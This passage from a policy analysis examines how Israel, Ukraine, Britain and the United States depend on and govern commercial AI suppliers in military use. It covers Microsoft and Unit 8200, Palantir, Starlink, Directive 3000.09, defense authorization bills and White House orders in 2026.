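Unit 8200's arrangement with Microsoft lacked these protections. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. The project went ahead under Sariel. One source said buying servers would have been much cheaper. The documents don't show whether any minister approved the project despite the warning, so it is unclear whether the unit was resisting civilian policy or carrying it out.

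The officials were right to worry about Europe. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has since complained to Ireland's data regulator that Microsoft's processing of the recordings facilitated war crimes (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*). If the regulator agreed, it could restrict what Microsoft does as a supplier to an Israeli intelligence unit.

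Berger, a lawyer who studies surveillance, thinks companies may have to act as a check because courts in many democracies defer to governments on security and an agency under pressure won't restrain itself. Unit 8200 was under particular pressure after failing to foresee the Hamas attack of October 2023. Leaving voters to correct their government is a weak alternative here because most Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank have no vote in Israel.

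Berger also acknowledges that agencies may avoid private suppliers if they fear a sudden cut-off, and that it is hard to say which products a company with scruples should withhold, since a spreadsheet, like cloud storage, can support mass surveillance. Microsoft cut off only certain subscriptions, and the ministry kept its Office and Windows licences. According to Globes, the military had moved much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google by May 2026, so future disputes are more likely to fall under terms that forbid the supplier to object.

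### Ukraine and Palantir

Ukraine depends on a foreign firm, Palantir, while fighting for its survival, and has gone further than Israel in treating the relationship as an exchange. Palantir has worked there since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Its software has helped with clearing mines, directing fire and battlefield intelligence, according to Lunden (2026). Ukrainska Pravda (2026) reported that by May 2026 Ukraine was using AI from the partnership to process large volumes of intelligence and plan strikes deep inside Russia.

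The extent of Ukraine's reliance on Palantir is less certain. The company's chief executive, Alex Karp, has claimed that its software is "responsible for the majority of targeting in Ukraine", but RazomUA's *Palantir in Kyiv* notes that there is little independent verification. If he is right, Palantir strongly influences what Ukrainian commanders see, which Small Wars Journal calls epistemic delegation. The United States is poorly placed to check this influence. American officials can trace a missile they gave Ukraine, but Small Wars Journal points out that such checks don't show how a private platform influenced the choice of target.

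In return, Ukraine offers battlefield data and a place to test products in combat. The Insider describes Ukraine as, in effect, Palantir's largest testing ground for military AI. In January 2026 Ukraine launched the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform that runs on Palantir software and holds images of enemy aircraft, including the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches in large numbers. Companies use it to train interceptor drones to find and destroy them without human help. Within four months, more than 100 companies were training over 80 models there.

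Military Times' *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (2026) describes Ukrainian companies training their own algorithms, though its headline implies that Palantir is learning from the data. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, only Ukrainian developers who pass a security check can access the Dataroom. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defense minister, spoke more loosely in May about "partners" training their models on Ukrainian data. Ukraine has not made clear whether Palantir is one of them, or what Palantir may keep from running the platform. Those terms will matter after the war, because the data is Ukraine's best bargaining chip and Ukraine can't take back what a company has already learned.

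Ukraine has kept alternatives to foreign firms. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *AI and Ukraine's defence strategy* lists Ukrainian AI tools already used to analyse combat data, detect Russian targets and plan missions, and the armed forces have their own battlefield management system, DELTA. The Dataroom also trains a hundred possible replacements, but it runs on Palantir's software, so Ukraine's effort to become independent relies partly on a platform it might one day need to leave.

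### The Starlink comparison

The Starlink satellite service connects Ukrainian units and many of their drones to the internet. It is not AI, but disputes over its coverage show what a foreign supplier can do during a battle.

Elon Musk, who controls Starlink's owner, SpaceX, has confirmed that in 2022 he refused an emergency request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage there, but later corrected this. In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a cut in coverage during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the Kherson region. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

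Refusing to extend a service is a vendor's decision about what to sell, although it can decide whether an operation goes ahead, whereas cutting off a service that soldiers already rely on breaks the understanding on which their commanders planned. Anyone judging how far Ukraine can trust the company needs to know which happened, and the public evidence establishes only the refusal.

Soldiers notice at once when Starlink stops working, but if a foreign company changed how its software ranks targets, Ukrainian officers might keep using it for weeks without knowing. The United States also has trouble with Starlink's supplier, SpaceX, though over money. Severini (2026) writes in *War by Other Means* that SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled during the Iran war over the subscription tier for unmanned munitions, and that the cost of each drone doubled as a result.

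### Britain's exposure to an American sanction

Britain's difficulty comes from another government's dispute with a supplier. According to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Palantir is the main route by which Claude reaches the British Ministry of Defence. Britain therefore faced what she calls "potential exposure" when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026. Allies that had built Claude into systems they share with the United States did not know whether they could keep using it, who would pay to remove it, or how soon Washington might demand its removal.

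Rosen, who runs a technology policy programme at Oxford, was describing a risk and named no British system that had to change. The legal restrictions have narrowed since she wrote. The surviving designation applies only to Pentagon work, so it doesn't seem to cover a purely British contract with Palantir, though it could still affect Britain through joint programmes. Palantir might also decide that keeping Claude for one ally costs too much when its largest military customer has banned it.

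In Feaver's theory, punishment falls on the agent that displeased the principal, but here part of it could fall on a different principal that had no complaint. British ministers couldn't vote on the designation and were not parties to the lawsuits that decided its scope. They could only choose whether to rely on Palantir in the first place, and on what terms.

Britain also gets little protection from Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on surveillance, which cover only Americans. Rosen notes that American mass surveillance of foreigners has worried allies since Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Microsoft's rule, by contrast, protects civilians in any country. The Pentagon could have done what Unit 8200 is accused of doing to Palestinians without breaching Anthropic's or OpenAI's limits.

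### What each government controlled

| Government | What it could decide | What it could not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Whose calls to collect, how to use them and which cloud to buy | Whether Microsoft kept serving Unit 8200, and how European law treated data stored there |
| Ukraine | Which developers could use its combat data, and which home-built tools to maintain | Palantir's product decisions, and where Starlink worked |
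| Britain | Whether to buy Claude through Palantir | Whether Washington sanctioned Anthropic, and which models Palantir went on offering |

All three governments kept the formal decision to use force, but they had no assurance that the tools would still be available a month later. Severini argues that even the United States could not solve this by nationalising a leading firm, because the staff would leave and the firm would lose its ability to innovate. Israel, Ukraine and Britain cannot nationalise an American company at all.

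Some Israelis want the country to build its own AI instead. Erez Askal, the head of Israel's national AI directorate, warned in November 2026 that countries without a plan would lose much of their sovereignty to foreign companies within five to seven years (The Jerusalem Post, *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*). He was mainly discussing electricity, water and health care. *Israel built the Iron Dome*, an opinion article in the same newspaper, calls for the 2027 budget to fund a leading model. Askal's directorate started with 120 million shekels, less than a quarter of the $200 million ceiling on one of the Pentagon's AI agreements. He accepts that Israel will need foreign partners.

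Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a cheaper option. An army that uses one doesn't have to negotiate for the weights, as the Pentagon does, but it still needs its own computers and people who can test the model. A model from an unfriendly country might also contain hidden faults that the army can't find.

How much open-weight models would help depends on which part of the system is foreign. With an open-weight model, Unit 8200 could have translated calls on its own machines, but it would still have needed somewhere to store them. Britain could replace Claude and still depend on Palantir to connect the model to its data. Ukraine would gain the most from such models in its interceptor drones, which need to work when the enemy jams their radio links, but the models would not replace Starlink.

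An army that builds its own systems also has no outside supplier that might object to how they are used. Israel made its own targeting software, including Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) summarises +972's reporting that at one point Lavender had flagged up to 37,000 Palestinians, and that staff often spent about 20 seconds checking each one. The military rejects this description and says the software only assists analysts. No foreign company could have withdrawn Lavender, and no supplier's terms of service applied to it. Any limits had to come from the army itself or from ministers with enough expert staff to examine its work.

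## Rules from Congress and the White House

In the United States, the main limit on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon wrote for itself. With a general rule, officials do not have to bargain with each developer separately, and the rule covers weapons the Pentagon builds as well as those it buys. The directive is a weak limit in one respect, because the Pentagon can rewrite it.

### Directive 3000.09

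Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explained that this requirement does not mean a person must approve each shot. A commander can study an area, judge that a weapon is suitable and lawful to use there, and switch it on. The weapon may then find and attack targets by itself. So the Pentagon's spokesman ruled out very little when he said during the Anthropic dispute that the Pentagon did not want weapons operating without human involvement.

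Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon twice, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve it before formal development. The group decides again before forces use the weapon, with the acquisition chief in place of the under secretary for research. The deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews for an "urgent military need".

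The directive binds the Pentagon, not its suppliers. It also concerns weapons, while much of the AI that matters in targeting is used before anyone picks a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. The present one covers weapons that "select and engage" targets on their own. A Senate bill published on govinfo, the government's document site, uses "identify, select, or engage" instead. That wording would add weapons that choose their own targets but leave the firing to a person, though it might still miss software like Maven that isn't part of any one weapon.

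The defense secretary can change the directive without asking Congress. On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump ordered him to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned in a letter quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) that weakening the reviews risked friendly fire and harm to civilians. The deadline fell in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

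OpenAI's contract refers to the January 2023 text of the directive. If the company is right that later changes don't apply to its contract, a looser directive would leave its model under the old rule while the Pentagon's other weapons moved to the new one.

### What Congress has enacted

Congress sets defense policy through the National Defense Authorization Act, one of the few bills it passes every year. So far it has used the act to get information about autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2024 act requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act requires yearly reports through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed.

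The 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, added waivers. The Pentagon must notify the committees within 30 days of granting one, in an unclassified document that names the weapon and gives the reason and expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out a gap, since the Pentagon does not have to send a new notice when a waiver runs past its expected end.

The same act contains nearly two dozen AI provisions. It bans some foreign products, such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and requires the Pentagon to write security standards for AI contractors and put them into its purchasing rules. It also requires a standard method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, but the method is not due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems with it. If the Pentagon meets Pete Hegseth's target of fielding new models within 30 days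 of release, most of the models in use today will have been replaced by then.

A "major" system is one that has at least 500 users a year and is no longer in research. Basumallik and colleagues worry that this definition could exclude the most powerful systems, which may have few users. For example, it would cover a widely used office assistant but not a model that thirty people used to plan raids.

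Congress also created a committee of senior officials to plan for much more advanced AI. It gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and required a report by the end of January 2027. At the end of June 2026, three months after the deadline for setting it up, there was still no public sign that it existed.

These provisions require the Pentagon to write standards but set almost none themselves. In April the Congressional Research Service concluded that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability. No statute resolved either issue in the Anthropic dispute, so "any lawful use" covered nearly everything the company objected to.

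### The Senate's answer to the Anthropic dispute

After the dispute, Democrats Elissa Slotkin, Adam Schiff, Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly each introduced a bill, Kelly's titled the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. None passed on its own. On 8 June, Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons introduced another bill, and the committee's Republican majority accepted most of it into their draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The committee approved the draft 18–9 (Breaking Defense, 2026).

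The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and explains in much more detail what that judgment requires. People would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, which would help investigators learn why software ranked one building above another. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. The draft would make the existing reviews law, but it does not mention waivers, so it is unclear whether they would still be allowed.

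The proposal would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets, which Gillibrand's bill would have banned. On surveillance, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. If the text is that broad, it would cover Dario Amodei's example of analysing purchased records and protect foreigners living in the country as well as citizens. Liang finds it less specific than the other Democrats' proposals.

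The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. It also makes the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for testing them under realistic conditions. Hegseth cut that office in 2025, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, which would have a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would have to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping a use of force.

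Neither version had become law by early December. On 14 July, a Senate motion to open debate got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats, who had written the bill's AI rules, blocked it in protest at the war with Iran. The House passed its own version eight days later by 216 to 212, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*.

On 3 December John Thune, the Senate majority leader, began moving a package that would combine the defense act with a stopgap funding bill before government funding ran out on 11 December. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, reported that the two parties were still negotiating, mainly over money for the Iran war, and had not released a text. The package could include the Senate's AI rules, the House's, or neither.

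### What the White House did

The White House moved faster than Congress. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement and sets up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that companies releasing models like Anthropic's Mythos had a duty to be careful about the models' "weaponization potential", as Stassis (2026) reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*.

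On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these actions amount to licensing in practice. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

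This power gives the government more control over developers than anything the Pentagon had in February, because it hurts the commercial business that lets a firm give up military work. The supply chain risk designation was meant to have a similar effect, but courts narrowed it. The government first used the designation to punish Anthropic for withholding Claude from some military uses, then used the stronger power to stop the company from offering newer models to anyone.

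Trump's order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 was part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI's filters can block requests, and the company updates them when it chooses. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement, unless the Pentagon's signature on the contract counts as approval.

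Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) takes this to mean companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The wording is narrower than that, since one refusal is not a pattern. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, but they report them to two White House advisers rather than to Congress.

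The memorandum also tries to rebuild the government's own expertise. It calls for a reserve of outside experts, a test range, special pay to attract AI specialists, and standard testing methods, which the NSA's director was to help write within 120 days. Much of this depends on money that only Congress can provide.

On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. Its commitments are voluntary. On 3 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.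 Palantir, whose software the armed forces would find hardest to replace, is not among the six.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who can change it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | The defense secretary | In force; the rewrite is overdue |
| Fiscal 2026 defense act | The Pentagon, and contractors through purchasing rules | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Law; most AI deadlines fall in 2027 and 2028 |
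| Fiscal 2027 defense act | Mainly the Pentagon | Still under negotiation | Not law |
| June order on early access | Developers that choose to take part | The president | In force |
| June memorandum on national security AI | Defense and intelligence agencies, and their suppliers through contracts | The president | In force |
| September accord | Companies that signed | The signatories | Voluntary; deadlines of 31 December and 31 January |

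### Playing one principal against the other

Officers who lose an argument with the president have often found allies in Congress, and something similar happened with Anthropic's limits. The Pentagon refused to accept them in February. Four months later, a Senate committee with a Republican majority approved rules that would have written similar limits into law. A statute would suit the company better than its contract did, because rival suppliers would have to work within the same limits.

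The committee's support has not yet given the company anything it can use, as one would expect from Harnly's study of the Air Force. The delay favours the executive branch and the developers who agree with it. Because "any lawful use" terms permit whatever the law allows, a deadlock over Iran also temporarily determined what the Pentagon could do with AI.

Developers can also look to Congress for favourable rules. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to use the same act to relax competition law for the industry.

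On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the services' scattered drone work under one four-star officer. A new combatant command needs Congress's authorisation, and the Senate committee's draft already included something similar. But a Pentagon memo of 30 November noted that, if legislation did not come, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The project's leaders planned to confer with Congress by the end of December and to send Trump their choice of commander a week later.

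The person going around Congress is a civilian appointed by the president, so this is not shirking by the armed forces. Any service that would lose its drones to the new command has reason to take its objections to Congress, as the Air Force did over the Space Force, though that delayed the new force by only two years.

The gap will probably widen, because Democrats won the House in November and take control on 3 January. The House cannot pass a law alone, but its committees can call developers and officials to testify and demand the waiver notices and annual reports that earlier acts require. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) already described a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon.

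### Statute or executive discretion

Supporters of executive discretion can argue that Congress moves too slowly for AI. Models change several times a year, and the assessments that Congress ordered in 2025 will finish in 2028. The president can give an order in June and expect results by September. However, the executive may not carry out orders as quickly as it issues them, since officials seem to have missed the September deadline for Directive 3000.09.

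Hegseth's larger claim is that rules slow the armed forces down. Paul Scharre, a specialist on autonomous weapons, disagrees in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). He blames delays on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change, and argues that forces need rules so that their weapons work as intended. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. After the second, the military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion. When troops stop trusting a weapon, they lose more time than a review would have taken.

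Secrecy is a better argument, since publishing exactly what a targeting system can do would help an enemy evade it. But a public rule can govern secret systems. Congress's waiver notices, for example, are unclassified, with a classified annex for the details. The White House has kept more secret than this argument justifies. The June memorandum has a classified annex, and outsiders cannot learn how the government tests models before release, even though the models are mostly commercial products.

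Statutes also last longer. Trump's memorandum cancelled Joe Biden's on the same subject in one sentence, and the next president can cancel Trump's just as easily. Trump's memorandum also states that it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Permanence is a drawback when the subject is technology, and Basumallik and colleagues suggest that any detailed rules should expire after a year or two, so that Congress has to revisit them. But Congress would then have to act on time. In 2026 a quarrel about Iran delayed the whole defense act for months, and a similar delay could let an expiring ban on domestic surveillance lapse without a vote to end it.

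Only a statute can bind the president, the Pentagon and the developers together. The accord relies on companies to monitor themselves, and the directive relies on the Pentagon to do the same. Neither gives an outside body the power to determine that the Pentagon has broken its own limits. A statute would at least let Congress hold hearings on a breach and cut off funding, and it would give courts a law to apply. However, outsiders often struggle to get a court to hear complaints about how the armed forces run themselves.

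Some of the rules in the House and Senate bills would stay relevant for a long time because they do not depend on which model the Pentagon is using. They include a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, a ban on monitoring people in the United States and a duty to name the responsible commander. Test methods and security standards depend on the model, so officials should be free to update them as long as they tell Congress. The executive has the better case for discretion over these methods and standards, but its strongest objections, speed and changing technology, hardly apply to the two bans or the duty to name a commander.
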